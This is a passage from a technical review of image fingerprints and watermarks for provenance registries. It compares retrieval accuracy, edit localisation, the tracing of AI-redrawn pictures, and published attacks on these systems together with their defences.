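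The middle column also casts doubt on the ranking of the methods. SSCD beats both versions of DINOv2 under the first rule but falls behind them under the second. SSCD is one of the three methods used to identify duplicates. The first rule removes any pair that SSCD places close together, even if the other two methods don't, and this removes some of SSCD's potential errors. PDQ and DINOv2-B benefit in the same way, but PDQ does only slightly worse without this advantage. The 2021 winner wasn't used to identify duplicates and leads under both rules, so its lead is more convincing.

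In this test, DINOv2 almost never confused two different photographs of one object, the worry raised in the previous section. The team looked up 1,000 other photographs of registered products at the threshold that lets through 1% of unregistered lookups. DINOv2-B matched them to the registered photograph in 0.3% of cases and DINOv2-S in practically none. SSCD had the highest rate, at 0.7%. The team separately counted 54 pictures that turned out to be recoloured or re-mounted versions of the registered photograph. In 216 lookups of these, SSCD returned the registered image 139 times, DINOv2-S 96 times and PDQ 31 times.

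Those 139 matches are errors if the goal is to find the file the manifest belongs to, but they are useful for finding where the picture came from. A news registry would face the same choice, because news work routinely produces near-copies. In the flood example, the camera's version and the picture desk's edited version each have a manifest, so the registry holds two records for what is visibly one photograph. A match with either is harmless as long as the registry links them and shows both. Frames taken a fraction of a second apart are harder, since they look nearly the same but neither comes from the other. The benchmark didn't test such sequences.

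Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend that services meant to identify designs group the variants of each design under one entry. They also advise treating a match as a pointer to candidate records, not as an identification.

### Why a second, geometric check did not recover more copies

A common remedy for false matches is to compare the query with the stored original in detail, which the team tried with two standard tools. SIFT finds small distinctive spots in each picture, such as the corner of a printed letter, and describes their surroundings. RANSAC then looks for the single geometric transformation that maps the most spots in one picture onto their counterparts in the other. There should be many spots that fit this transformation, called inliers, if the query is a true copy and few if the pictures are unrelated.

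A reliable geometric check would let a registry loosen its retrieval threshold to catch more true copies, because the check would reject the wrong matches. The results for DINOv2-S were as follows.

| Retrieval threshold allows | Inliers required | Copies detected | Wrong records in 26,820 lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million comparisons | no check | 61.2% | 180 |
| 1% of unregistered lookups | 9 | 60.9% | 124 |
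| 1% of unregistered lookups | 12 | 60.4% | 104 |
| 1% of unregistered lookups | 278 | 20.6% | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 comparisons | 12 | 79.3% | 4,390 |
| 1 in 10,000 comparisons | 266 | 26.8% | 146 |

With the loosest retrieval threshold and a minimum of 12 inliers, detection rises to 79.3%, but 16% of lookups for unregistered images return a wrong record. Bringing errors back to about the original level requires a minimum of 266 inliers, which heavily altered copies rarely have. The near-copies do have that many; two phone cases with the same artwork, for example, match at hundreds of points. The geometric check confirms that two pictures share content, but it doesn't show whether they have separate records.

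The check did help at the strict end, where requiring 12 inliers removed about four in ten wrong records and lowered detection by less than one percentage point. With PDQ, it halved the wrong records, from 267 to 134, and detection fell from 49.5% to 48.1%. That trade-off might suit a service for which wrong records are worse than missed ones, but the service would have to store the originals and so lose the privacy advantage of a registry that holds only manifests and fingerprints.

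Black and colleagues got a clearer benefit from a second stage in SImProv. On two million images, their learned comparison network raised recall@1 from 94.5% to 97.5% for copies with ordinary changes. However, the network was meant to correct ranking errors caused by compressed descriptors, and every query in the test had an original in the registry, so the result doesn't show how well the network handles unregistered images.

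### Why results on DISC21 exaggerate the differences

Kazempourradi and colleagues also ran their methods with 25,000 reference images from DISC21, the 2021 challenge's dataset. The table compares the micro-average precision (µAP) on the two collections.

| Fingerprint | Product photographs | DISC21 subset |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 challenge winner | 81.5% | 91.7% |
| SSCD | 76.3% | 79.5% |
| DINOv2-S | 70.3% | 44.4% |
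| CLIP | 65.7% | 23.4% |
| PDQ | 52.0% | 29.5% |
| ISCC (64 bits) | 49.1% | 26.9% |

The winner leads DINOv2-S by 11 points on the product photographs and by 47 on DISC21. According to the team, the lead is larger on DISC21 because many of its altered copies were made with the same software library that the specialised models used in training.

The winner's own paper, *Contrastive Learning with Large Memory Bank and Negative Embedding Subtraction* (Yokoo, 2021), supports this. Yokoo chose the training alterations based on how the organisers had built the dataset, and adjusted their strength by eye until the results looked like the actual copies. In a last step, the model also trained on pairs of copies and originals that the organisers had released, which alone raised µAP from 64.4% to 75.6% on the development queries whose answers were still secret. The benchmark took its 3,000 pairs from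 the same development set, so the winning model may have trained on some of them.

The winner scored 63.5% on the challenge's final test, which had one million references and harder edits, compared with 91.7% on the subset. To check whether the model had simply memorised the reference images, Yokoo replaced them with other images in the last two training steps, and the score fell by only 0.6 points. The model's advantage therefore seems to come from learning the style of the alterations, which helps less when people alter pictures in other ways.

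Some of the gap could still be real. Douze and colleagues deliberately made DISC21 harder than ordinary use. Human editors spent about three minutes on each image and used two to five tools, and the automatic changes favoured difficult cases. A specialised detector may well help more with such copies than with a resized product photo. A newspaper's registry would probably fall between the two collections, since it contains photographs like DISC21's but its copies have mostly undergone milder changes. DISC21's organisers also removed near-identical pairs from the reference set, a simplification shared with the product test, so neither collection shows how well a method works on an uncleaned archive.

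### Evidence from larger registries

Black and colleagues tested SImProv on 100 million artworks from the portfolio site Behance. They shrank 1,000 of them, some to a tenth of their size, and searched for the originals. SImProv ranked the original first for 99.9% of them. An earlier version of the system fell from 99.7% with one million images to 98.5% with 100 million. Shrinking is an easy change for any fingerprint to handle. With a harder mix of changes, the share of originals ranked first fell more for both versions as the registry grew, but the original was still among the first 100 results about as often, where a second stage can still find it.

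Search time is also manageable. In *Efficient and Accurate Image Provenance Analysis*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the 2021 winner's descriptor to search ten million images in 0.22 seconds, compared with 0.11 seconds for ten thousand. They measured accuracy on much smaller collections, where the task was to find every image related to the query by editing. In a collection of 110,075 images, the first 100 results contained 87% of the related images on average. In a collection of 9,959 images, built from edits posted on Reddit, they contained 42%. The result was worse in the smaller collection, so the kind of editing evidently mattered more here than the number of images.

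None of these tests measured how often an unregistered image is matched to a wrong record, the error that grows with the registry. Facebook had to deal with this error in practice. In 2021 its system compared billions of images a day with a database of hundreds of millions, but Douze and colleagues give no error rates for the system.

The operator of a large registry could estimate the false-match rate from its own data. *Benchmarking unsupervised near-duplicate image detection* (2019) describes a method that starts with a random sample of pictures assumed to have no near-duplicate in the collection. Software compares each picture with the entire collection and keeps only the closest pairs, which are the most likely to be false matches. A threshold that rejects all of these should reject the easier pairs too. With ten million entries, a sample of 500 pictures gives five billion comparisons.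 At a rate of one in a billion, that allows five false matches, which meets the benchmark's minimum. But 500 pictures are a small sample of what people might look up, and someone would still have to inspect the closest pairs to decide which are errors.

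## Can retrieval find the original of a partly edited or AI-edited image?

When someone edits part of a photograph, a search usually still ranks the original first, but the match is often too weak for the registry to accept. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured both effects on 6,000 edited copies of 500 registered product photographs. Each edit changed one irregular patch covering 1%, 3%, 10% or 25% of the picture. The software pasted in part of another photograph, duplicated another part of the same one, filled the patch to match its surroundings, shifted its colours, or covered it with a label containing new text. Some copies then went through JPEG compression, shrinking, or a crop of 5% from each edge.

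SSCD ranked the true original first for 97.9% of the copies, DINOv2-S for 93.4%, PDQ for 74.6% and the ISCC Image-Code for 50.2%. Cropping probably explains most of PDQ's misses, because about a quarter of the copies were cropped and a hash that missed all of those and no others would score about 75%.

The results change when the match must also pass a threshold, here one meant to let through 1% of lookups for unregistered images. SSCD's score passed for 99% of the copies with 1% of their area changed, but for only 33% of those with a quarter changed.

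### Ranking first and passing the threshold

The original ranks first if it is more similar to the query than every other entry, even if its similarity is below the threshold for a match. Suppose the edited flood photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to its original and at most 0.4 to anything else in the registry. The original ranks first, but if the threshold is 0.7, the registry reports no match.

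The operator can't simply lower the threshold to 0.5, because near-copies of registered pictures, such as the phone cases in the previous section, would then also pass. A recoloured logo has much the same effect on the descriptor whether a forger changed the photograph or the manufacturer sells both versions.

Tests on product photographs may overstate how much large edits would hurt retrieval of news pictures. Many of these photographs show one object on a white background, and the software placed each patch where the picture had texture, so a patch covering a quarter of the frame could replace much of the product. A patch of the same size would leave plenty of distinctive detail in a photograph of a flooded street.

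A low score is also a poor sign of tampering. An edit to one percent of a 12-megapixel photograph changes 120,000 pixels, enough to replace a face, but hardly affects SSCD's score. A harmless crop can lower the score much more. Software has to compare the picture with the original to find out whether and where someone edited it.

### How software locates the edit

To compare the query with the stored original, the software first aligns them so that each pixel lies over its counterpart. It then computes a difference map, which gives the size of the difference between the two images at each position. Finally, it marks the positions where the difference exceeds a threshold.

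Kazempourradi and colleagues tried two ways to align the pictures. SIFT with RANSAC, used in the previous section's geometric check, succeeded for 95.6% of the edits. DISK and LightGlue, two neural networks that find and match distinctive points, succeeded for 99.0%. The team set each map's threshold so that the map wrongly marked 1% of the pixels in unedited copies that had gone through the same compression, shrinking or cropping. They set the thresholds on half of the originals and tested on the other half.

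The scores in the table are F1 scores, which combine missed pixels and false alarms:

F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of edited pixels the software marked, FP is the number of unedited pixels it marked, and FN is the number of edited pixels it missed. A perfect map scores 1.

| Difference map | F1, SIFT alignment | F1, LightGlue alignment | F1, SIFT, best threshold in hindsight |
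|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred pixel difference | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| All five other maps combined | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| LPIPS (features from a neural network) | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| SSIM (local structure) | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| DINOv2-S, patch by patch | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| PDQ on an 8 × 8 grid of tiles | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The simplest map, made by subtracting one picture from the other and blurring the result, did best. PDQ failed because JPEG compression alone flips bits in the hashes of such small tiles, so the threshold had to be set too high to detect most edits. The combined map did best on the crop, where it scored 0.74 with LightGlue and 0.62 with SIFT.

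The 1% false-alarm rate limits the F1 score for small edits. If an edit covers 1% of the picture and the software marks all of it plus 1% of the rest, about half of the marked pixels are wrong and F1 is 0.67. For an edit covering a quarter of the picture, F1 could reach 0.99 at the same false-alarm rate.

How well edits could be located also depended on their type. New text was the easiest to locate (F1 of 0.93), followed by changed colours (0.84). Patches that a neural network had filled to match their surroundings were the hardest (0.56). When the network fills a plain background well, few pixels change, so there is little to find.

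These scores assume the software already has the right original. If an edit counts as a failure whenever the search ranks another picture first, the pixel-difference score falls from 0.75 to 0.73 with SSCD, 0.69 with DINOv2-S, 0.53 with PDQ and 0.35 with ISCC. It would fall further if the match also had to pass the threshold.

The test did not include whole images output by a diffusion model. Such a model can slightly alter the background even when the user asks only for one new object (see the section on generative editing). A threshold chosen using JPEG copies might then mark much of the image as edited.

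### How SImProv learns which differences matter

A plain pixel difference treats all changes alike, so an operator has to choose a threshold that separates compression from editing. SImProv instead learns this distinction from examples. Black and colleagues train separate networks for search and comparison because the search should ignore edits and the comparison should reveal them.

The comparison begins with optical flow, an estimate of how far each point in the query has moved from its place in the original. If the estimated shift at position (x, y) is (ρ_x, ρ_y), the software maps

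(x, y) → (x + ρ_x, y + ρ_y)

and resamples the query accordingly. Unlike the single transformation that RANSAC fits, the flow can differ from point to point, so it can also undo uneven warping. Gradients can pass through this step, which lets the alignment and the comparison train together.

One network then extracts features from both pictures, and another combines them into a list of 256 numbers. SImProv uses this list to produce a verdict, "harmless" or "manipulated", and a 7 × 7 map showing where the manipulation is. The training loss weights errors in the verdict and the map equally.

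The comparison and search models train on the same 6,364 originals and 21,197 Photoshopped versions from a collection called PSBattles. During training, the software also adds noise, compression, padding and similar damage to the images. The target map marks only the Photoshop edit, so the comparison network is trained to mark only that edit in its own map.

Black and colleagues scored the maps with the same overlap measure as in the ReliaGuard study. SImProv scored 0.565, and the next best method, which compared features from a general-purpose network after the same alignment, scored 0.243. In a study of 200 picture pairs, each judged by five participants, people chose SImProv's map as the clearest of nine in 84.6% of cases.

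Plain pixel comparison did much worse here than in the benchmark. Even with alignment, its overlap score was 0.231, while the benchmark F1 of 0.75 corresponds to an overlap of about 0.6. The harmless damage was probably heavier in this test, and the pixel comparison was also limited to the coarse 7 × 7 grid. People's Photoshop edits may also be harder to locate than a single artificial patch. A learned comparison seems most worthwhile when copies are heavily degraded, and a newspaper that mostly sees lightly compressed copies might do well with pixel subtraction.

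SImProv's grid limits the precision of its map. Each of the 49 cells covers about 2% of the picture, so the map can show roughly where a face was replaced but can't outline it. SImProv also blanks the map when it classifies the changes as harmless, which can hide an edit.

Its second stage, which re-orders the first 100 search results, helps most with badly damaged edits. In a registry of two million images, it raised the share of manipulated and distorted copies whose original ranked first from 80.6% to 91.4%. The first 100 results contained the original in 92.7% of cases, so 91.4% is close to the most that re-ordering could achieve.

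### Finding the source of a redrawn picture

All of these methods are designed for images that keep most of the original pixels in some form. When a diffusion model redraws the flood photograph as a night scene, it may replace all of them. In *Origin Identification for Text-Guided Image-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), Wang, Sun and colleagues (a different group from the one behind ReliaGuard) defined finding the source of such a picture as a separate task and built OriPID, a dataset for training and testing methods on it.

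OriPID takes its photographs from DISC21. For training, GPT-4o wrote 20 editing prompts for each of 100,000 originals, and Stable Diffusion 2 used them to produce two million edited images. The test uses 5,000 other originals, placed among a million reference images. Seven generators each edited all 5,000, and only one of them, Stable Diffusion 2, was also used to produce training images.

The main measure is mean average precision (mAP). Each query has one correct answer, so a query scores 1 if the original ranks first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on. The mAP is the mean of these scores.

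Existing fingerprints did badly. SSCD almost always found the source of a partly edited product photograph, but on the redrawn pictures it reached an mAP of 14.8% and ranked the original first for 12.5% of them. The 2021 challenge winner reached 6.3%, DINOv2 4.3% and CLIP 2.9%. Even AnyPattern, a copy detector designed to cope with unfamiliar alterations, reached only 29.1%.

Training on redrawn pictures helps mainly with pictures from the same generator. One network reached 87.1% on pictures from Stable Diffusion 2 but only 30.5% on those from ColorfulXL. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in each generator's look, such as its colours and textures, which are strong enough that a small classifier could identify a picture's generator 95.9% of the time. A network that learns to discount one generator's look can still be misled by another's, and a registry can't know which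 generator someone will use.

### Why a linear transformation might work for many generators

The proposed solution starts from the way these models add noise to a compressed picture and remove it again. With z for the autoencoder's numbers for the original and ε for the random noise, the noisy version is

z_t = √ᾱ · z + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε.

The number ᾱ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the original remains. Guided by the prompt, the model then makes an estimate ε̂ of the noise and removes it. If one treats this as a single step, although the models take many, the result is

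z′ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ) · ε̂) / √ᾱ.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the difference between the redrawn picture and its source:

z′ − z = √((1 − ᾱ) / ᾱ) · (ε − ε̂).

A well-trained model should estimate the noise closely, so the autoencoder's encoding of a redrawn picture, z′, should already be fairly near the encoding of its source, z. The method multiplies each encoding by a matrix W, chosen to make (z′ − z) · W as close to zero as possible. A matrix of zeros would meet this goal but give every picture the same result, so training also pushes the results for unrelated pictures apart.

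| Method | mAP, Stable Diffusion 2 | mAP, mean of six other generators |
|---|---|---|
| Trained descriptor (CosFace loss) | 87.1% | 52.2% |
| Trained descriptor (softmax loss) | 82.7% | 55.0% |
| QAConv-GS, designed to generalise | 78.8% | 75.8% |
| Autoencoder numbers, unchanged | 51.0% | 46.9% |
| Autoencoder numbers multiplied by W | 88.8% | 86.6% |

The advertised gain of 31.6 points compares 86.6% with 55.0%, the best result from an ordinary trained descriptor on unfamiliar generators. The lead over QAConv-GS is smaller, at 10.8 points, but that method takes 875 times as long per comparison. With W, the true original ranked first for 84.5% of pictures from the six unfamiliar generators.

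The fourth row supports the first half of the argument. The autoencoder was not trained on redrawn pictures, yet its numbers beat every existing fingerprint in the test.

The results on six unfamiliar generators are better evidence for using one W with other generators than the theoretical argument, which Wang and colleagues present as a proof. The argument relies on the observation that matrices trained for different generators have nearly proportional singular values. Singular values describe how strongly a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors, but not in which directions, so two matrices could share them and suppress quite different changes. The autoencoder's weights also differed between Stable Diffusion 2 and the other generators, so they weren't simply reusing the same one.

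Every query in this test has an original among the references, so the test doesn't measure false matches. As with CLIP in the product benchmark, a method can rank originals well and still miss many of them when the threshold is strict enough to keep false matches rare. On unfamiliar generators, strong blur lowered the method's score by only 3.7 points and heavy JPEG compression by 0.3. Cropping could lower it much more, because each of the autoencoder's numbers belongs to a fixed position in the picture, and a crop moves the content to other positions.

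The derivation also assumes that the editor starts from a noisy version of the original. InstructPix2Pix doesn't meet this assumption because it starts from pure noise and uses the original as a reference. Many newer instruction-following editors also use the original as a reference. All seven generators in OriPID date from 2024 or earlier, so a registry would need to test the method on current editors before relying on it.

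### EditTrack: testing a source by editing it again

After a search finds a likely source, another method can test whether the picture came from it. *EditTrack* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an AI editor made one picture from another and, if so, which editor was used.

Suppose a fact-checker has the flood photograph and a night scene that may derive from it. EditTrack first uses a captioning model to describe both pictures and combines the descriptions into an editing prompt. Each candidate editor then applies this prompt to the flood photograph and, separately, to the night scene. If one of the editors made the night scene from the photograph, both of its new pictures should resemble the night scene. The edited photograph should resemble it because an editor tends to give similar results for similar prompts, and the re-edited night scene should because it already contains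 the requested change. Other editors would give visibly different results.

The software measures the resemblance in six ways, covering layout, content and colour. With two new pictures from each of five candidate editors, this gives 60 numbers for every pair. A small neural network uses these numbers to select either one of the editors or "not edited from this picture".

Jiang and colleagues tested EditTrack on 500 true pairs and 400 false ones. It judged 98.3% of the pairs correctly, and 97.6% when it also had to name the right editor. It wrongly accepted 4 of the 400 false pairs. Almost all the true pairs it missed came from Step1X-Edit, where it failed on 10%. A check based on the Watermark Anything mark recognised about two thirds of the true pairs.

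EditTrack was less reliable on an editor it had not been trained on. The team left one editor, FireFlow, out of the training and added the answer "edited by an unknown model". EditTrack then detected 91% of FireFlow's edits. But it also accepted about 22% of the false pairs, up from 1%, mostly by attributing them to the unknown model, so that answer is weak evidence against anyone. New editors appear often, and none of the five in the test dates from 2026.

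EditTrack requires too much computation to serve as a search method. With five candidate editors, it makes ten new edits for every pair of images. A shortlist of 100 pictures would need 1,000 edits, and if each took ten seconds, one query would occupy a graphics card for nearly three hours. At an error rate of 1% per false pair, it would also wrongly accept about one picture on the list. EditTrack makes more sense as a last check on one or two candidates. It also requires the original picture and access to the editors, which could be a problem if a company has withdrawn the relevant model.

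### When does "the original" stop meaning much?

The equation for redrawn pictures roughly shows how a picture loses its connection to its source. The factor √((1 − ᾱ) / ᾱ) multiplies every error in the model's estimate of the noise. It is 1 when ᾱ is 0.5, 3 when ᾱ is 0.1, and about 10 when ᾱ is 0.01. As ᾱ approaches zero, almost nothing of the original reaches the model, and the prompt and the random noise determine the picture. The software still took the newspaper's photograph as input, but any other photograph would have produced much the same result.

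One could define the original as the picture that someone gave to the editor. Jiang and colleagues use a similar definition, in which picture A counts as an edit of picture B if some candidate editor and some prompt would turn B into A. As editors improve, this definition covers too many pairs of pictures, because a capable editor with a long enough prompt could turn the flood photograph into almost any picture, including unrelated ones. EditTrack works partly because its prompts are short captions, which can't supply the details that a true source would.

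For recovering records, it matters more whether the redrawn picture can still be matched to one photograph rather than to others like it. Suppose two photographers stood side by side in the flooded street, and an editor turned one of their pictures into a night scene. If the position of the boat and the reflections in the water still match only one of the two pictures, a fact-checker can treat that photograph as the original. If the night scene keeps only a street, some water and a boat, it fits both equally well. Returning one photographer's record would then be a guess, and could credit or blame the wrong person.

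Neither OriPID nor EditTrack tests whether a method can match an AI-edited image to the right one of two near-identical originals. OriPID's references come from DISC21, whose organisers removed near-identical pictures. EditTrack's false pairs include two frames from the same video, but no AI editor had changed those frames. A suitable test would take two neighbouring video frames, redraw one with increasing amounts of noise, and record the noise level at which a method can no longer match the result to the correct frame.

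## What can a deliberate attacker do to either method?

An attacker looks for the change that does the most damage to a watermark or fingerprint with the least visible difference, whereas compression, crops and AI edits damage them by accident. Someone who wants to pass off the flood photograph as a new disaster needs the lookup to fail, while the propagandist with the fabricated dam picture needs it to return the newspaper's record.

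*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Google's watermark for AI-generated pictures, calls these two goals removal and forgery. For fingerprints, the first is usually called evasion. Fingerprints are also open to a third kind of attack, in which someone who has only the fingerprint tries to find out what the picture shows.

An attacker's chances depend on their access to the network. An attacker with white-box access has a complete copy of the network and can calculate how each pixel affects its output, while one with black-box access can only submit pictures to a service and see its answers. Gowal and colleagues also consider whether the attacker knows any secret keys, how many queries the service allows, and whether the attacker has the same picture with and without its watermark. Such pairs make attacks much easier because they expose the watermark.

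TrustMark, Pixel Seal, PDQ, SSCD and DINOv2 are all free to download, so it is realistic to assume that an attacker has white-box access to them. Li and colleagues assume white-box access for fingerprints in general. They point out that C2PA favours computing fingerprints on the user's own device for privacy, and a determined user can extract the model from it.

### Breaking and forging fingerprint matches

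Kazempourradi and colleagues attacked the fingerprints in their benchmark, using 100 product photographs per test. When they limited the change in each colour value to 2 levels out of 255, the altered pictures had a PSNR of 47.3 dB, so the change was practically invisible. They counted a forgery as successful only if an unrelated picture became the top match for the chosen registered photograph and passed the threshold.

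| Fingerprint | Matches broken, limit of 2 levels | Matches forged |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 challenge winner | 100% | 100% (limit of 8 levels) |
| SSCD | 100% | 97% (8 levels) |
| DINOv2-S | 100% | 36% (8 levels) |
| CLIP | 100% | 5% (8 levels) |
| ISCC Image-Code | 81% | 4% (16 levels) |
| PDQ | 22% | 6% (16 levels) |

PDQ resisted evasion best, but the share of broken matches still rose to 56% at 4 levels and 97% at 8. An attacker who doesn't mind changing the framing can break a PDQ match more easily with an ordinary crop. The ISCC code did badly because of its border trimming. On a white background, a faint change can determine whether the software trims the border, which changes the whole code. News photographs rarely have such backgrounds, so the code might resist evasion better on them.

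Forging a match was easiest against the two fingerprints that recover the most altered copies. At 4 levels, the attack already succeeded for 87% of pictures against the 2021 winner and 60% against SSCD. These rates are upper limits for a large registry, because the test used a looser threshold than the benchmark's main one.

The team also tried attacks without access to the target model, by calculating the changes on other models. With changes limited to 8 levels, these attacks never worked against PDQ and worked against the 2021 winner for only 10% of pictures. They defeated SSCD and every version of DINOv2, but SSCD and the small DINOv2 were among the models used to calculate the changes. Keeping a model secret therefore seems to help only if it isn't closely related to a public one.

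With 100 pictures per test, a result of 100% is compatible with a true rate of about 96%. The attacks were also simple, so a more skilled attacker would probably do better against the hashes.

### Why a robust score is easy to steer

A learned descriptor is useful because its similarity score s varies smoothly with the pixels. If a copy differs slightly from the original, its score differs slightly too. But a smooth score also has a slope, which shows an attacker with the model which way to move each pixel. For a small change δ,

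s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + Σ g_i · δ_i,

where g_i is the slope of the score with respect to colour value i. If no value may move by more than ε, the largest possible shift in the score is

ε · Σ |g_i|.

Compression noise pushes some values the right way and others the wrong way, so most of the terms cancel. If the signs are random, the typical shift is only

ε · √(Σ g_i²).

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for these networks, has 150,528 values. If the score is equally sensitive to all of them, an attacker's deliberate change moves it about 388 times (√150,528) as far as random noise of the same strength. A descriptor that withstands heavy compression can therefore still fail completely after an invisible change.

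The last step of PDQ has no usable gradient because it turns each coefficient into a 0 or a 1. This protects the hash only partly, since the coefficients themselves vary smoothly, and it protects better against forgery than against evasion. To break a match at Meta's threshold of 31 bits, an attacker has to flip 32 bits and can choose those whose coefficients are close to the median. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits, so a forger has to flip about 97 of those, and many of their coefficients are far from the median.

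Kazempourradi and colleagues use smoothness to explain why the best copy detectors are the easiest to forge. Smoothness can't be the whole explanation, since DINOv2 and CLIP are also smooth and were just as easy to evade. CLIP's low forgery rate may be due more to its very strict threshold.

### What a published fingerprint reveals

C2PA manifests contain the fingerprint, so anyone who reads a manifest can study it. To find out how much of an image can be recovered from its fingerprint, Kazempourradi and colleagues trained a network to turn fingerprints back into thumbnails of 64 × 64 pixels. They tested it on the fingerprints of 5,000 photographs that were not in its training data.

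Thumbnails rebuilt from learned descriptors showed the colours, the layout and the kind of object, but identifying the exact picture from them was much harder. When the team searched the 5,000 pictures using thumbnails rebuilt from DINOv2-S, the original ranked first in 1.7% of cases, compared with 0.02%, or one picture, by chance. For PDQ the figure was 0.2%, or about ten pictures.

These percentages understate the problem for a newspaper that registers sensitive photographs before publishing them. Even a blurry thumbnail can show that the picture is of a flooded street. Someone who has a copy of a photograph can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the stored one, without rebuilding the image.

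A secret key helps with both. Against the benchmark's keyed version of DINOv2-S, a network trained with the wrong key produced only the average of all the pictures and did no better than chance at identifying them. With the right key, an attacker identified 0.8%. The team therefore recommends keeping unkeyed descriptors on the registry's server and publishing only keyed or otherwise meaningless identifiers. It does not claim that the keyed version is impossible to invert. For instance, the test didn't cover an attacker who collects many published pictures together with their keyed fingerprints.

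The keyed version detected fewer altered copies in the retrieval test, and the key doesn't prevent evasion. The attack calculated on other models also defeated the keyed version, because it changes the underlying DINOv2 descriptor, which an attacker can do without the key. A key also makes public checking harder, because a browser must either contain the key to compute the fingerprint itself or send the picture, or an unkeyed descriptor of it, to the registry.

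### Removing and copying watermarks

An attacker who has a watermark's decoder can usually make the payload unreadable. In *Decoupling Defense Strategies for Robust Image Watermarking*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) used the decoders to attack eight learned watermarks and left 48% to 82% of the bits correct, even though they had first trained most of the watermarks to resist attacks. Regeneration by a diffusion model, which doesn't require the decoder, left 54% to 74% correct. The regeneration theorem described earlier limits what any faint watermark can withstand.

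An attacker may need even less to copy a mark onto another picture. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) reports copying marks, including those of TrustMark and Video Seal, from a single marked picture, though the method sometimes blurred water, trees, grass or clouds. *Reject and Report* (2026) finds that one marked picture is also enough to copy watermarks that a generator builds in. In tests in *PP-Mark* (2026), detectors accepted 95% of forged Tree-Ring marks and all forged Gaussian Shading marks.

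Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *MetaSeal* that forgery does more harm than removal when the purpose is to identify a source. A picture that has lost its mark is like one that was never marked, but a forged mark blames or credits the wrong person. They also see a conflict between defending against removal and defending against forgery, because a watermark that tolerates more altered versions of a picture also makes a verifier accept more pictures, some of which may be forgeries.

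### Training on attacked pictures

The most direct defence is to include attacks in the training, much as the noise layer includes compression. This is adversarial training, and ARIA applies it to retrieval. With θ for the network's weights and L for the contrastive loss, ARIA minimises

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ].

Each training step first searches for small changes δ that make the loss as high as possible, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. Li and colleagues tested the resulting model on edited images from PSBattles, whose originals were in a registry with two million other images. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 levels and had to still work after the images were saved as JPEGs. The table shows how often the original ranked first.

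| Model | Edited pictures | Same, attacked | Edited and distorted pictures | Same, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, trained on PSBattles | 80.1% | 0.0% | 55.3% | 0.0% |
| No defence, trained on a million artworks | 88.6% | 0.4% | 84.7% | 1.0% |
| ARIA, trained on the same artworks | 91.6% | 85.1% | 86.7% | 69.7% |

The paper's abstract compares ARIA with the first row, but the second row is the fairer comparison. It shows that most of the gain without an attack came from better training data, while almost all of the gain under attack came from the adversarial training. Training took about twice as long. For copies that were distorted but not edited, recall without an attack fell from 97.8% to 96.4%.

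The protection weakens against stronger attacks. In a smaller test, recall was 51% when an attacker could change pixel values by up to 16 levels and 10% at 32 levels, where the changes are much easier to see. ARIA's results still show that training can make a smooth score hard to steer, by making its slope so shallow that an attacker needs a visible change. These tests measured only ranking, so they don't show how many attacked copies would pass a registry's threshold.

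Adversarial training had a larger drawback for OSCAR-Net, the fingerprint meant to reject edited pictures. With the strongest defence, OSCAR-Net distinguished 66% of attacked edits from their originals, up from 23%, but it matched 38% of harmless copies, down from 66%.

Li and colleagues also used adversarial training to defend the comparison network that maps edits for the viewer. Without this training, an attacker could make the network miss an edit or highlight any area they chose, and the overlap between its map and the true edit was 5.1% under attack. The training raised this to 44.9%, but lowered the overlap on unattacked pictures from 58.1% to 55.9%.

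### Moving the marked picture out of reach

Adversarial training normally changes the decoder, and Chen and colleagues found that this can make a watermark harder to read even on undamaged pictures. Their system, AdvMark, mainly trains the encoder instead. The encoder learns to produce marked pictures that lie far from the points where the decoder's output would change. Training adjusts the decoder only when it recovers fewer than 95% of the bits under attack.

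In a second stage, the software adjusts each marked picture individually to withstand compression, noise and regeneration. It also keeps the picture within a distance δ of the first version to limit any loss of tolerance. If the first version tolerates any change up to a distance α, the new version still tolerates any change up to α − δ. This argument depends on the first version's tolerance, which the team tested but did not prove.

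Both stages are necessary, since an attacker with the decoder reduced bit accuracy to 0.50 when the first was omitted, and regeneration reduced it to 0.54 when the second was. With both stages, a 100-bit version kept practically every bit against the attacker with the decoder and 93% after regeneration, at a PSNR of 38.9 dB. A watermark with seven wrong bits out of 100 would pass the expected-payload test, but an error-correcting code like TrustMark's default one could not correct that many. The 30-bit version kept 87% of its bits after regeneration, or about 26, which is fewer than the 28 needed for a false-positive rate of one in a million.

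Some of the comparison figures are odd. MBRS, for example, read 98% of the bits after JPEG compression but only 93% from undamaged pictures. The lead over other methods may therefore depend partly on how the team retrained them.

AdvMark did not stop an attacker who could only query the decoder. Such an attacker starts with a heavily damaged picture and improves it for as long as the mark stays unreadable. The attack therefore always succeeds, but the quality of the resulting picture varies. Chen and colleagues report that attacking AdvMark this way caused a large loss of quality, about 15 dB of PSNR.

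### Protecting a fingerprint that is already in use

A registry that has fingerprinted millions of pictures can't easily switch to a newly trained model. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes DualShield, which doesn't change the model. Before a picture is published, the software alters it invisibly so that its copies will match more firmly. At lookup, it adds random noise to the two pictures being compared, checks whether they match, repeats this many times and uses the majority result.

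Across eight learned fingerprints, the average success rate of white-box evasion fell from 98.6% to 11.8%, and that of black-box evasion fell from 20.6% to 1.3%. Some fingerprints became less robust to ordinary changes.

The majority vote also gives a guarantee. If σ is the strength of the noise and p a cautious estimate of the share of noisy comparisons that match, then no change to the query smaller than

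R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

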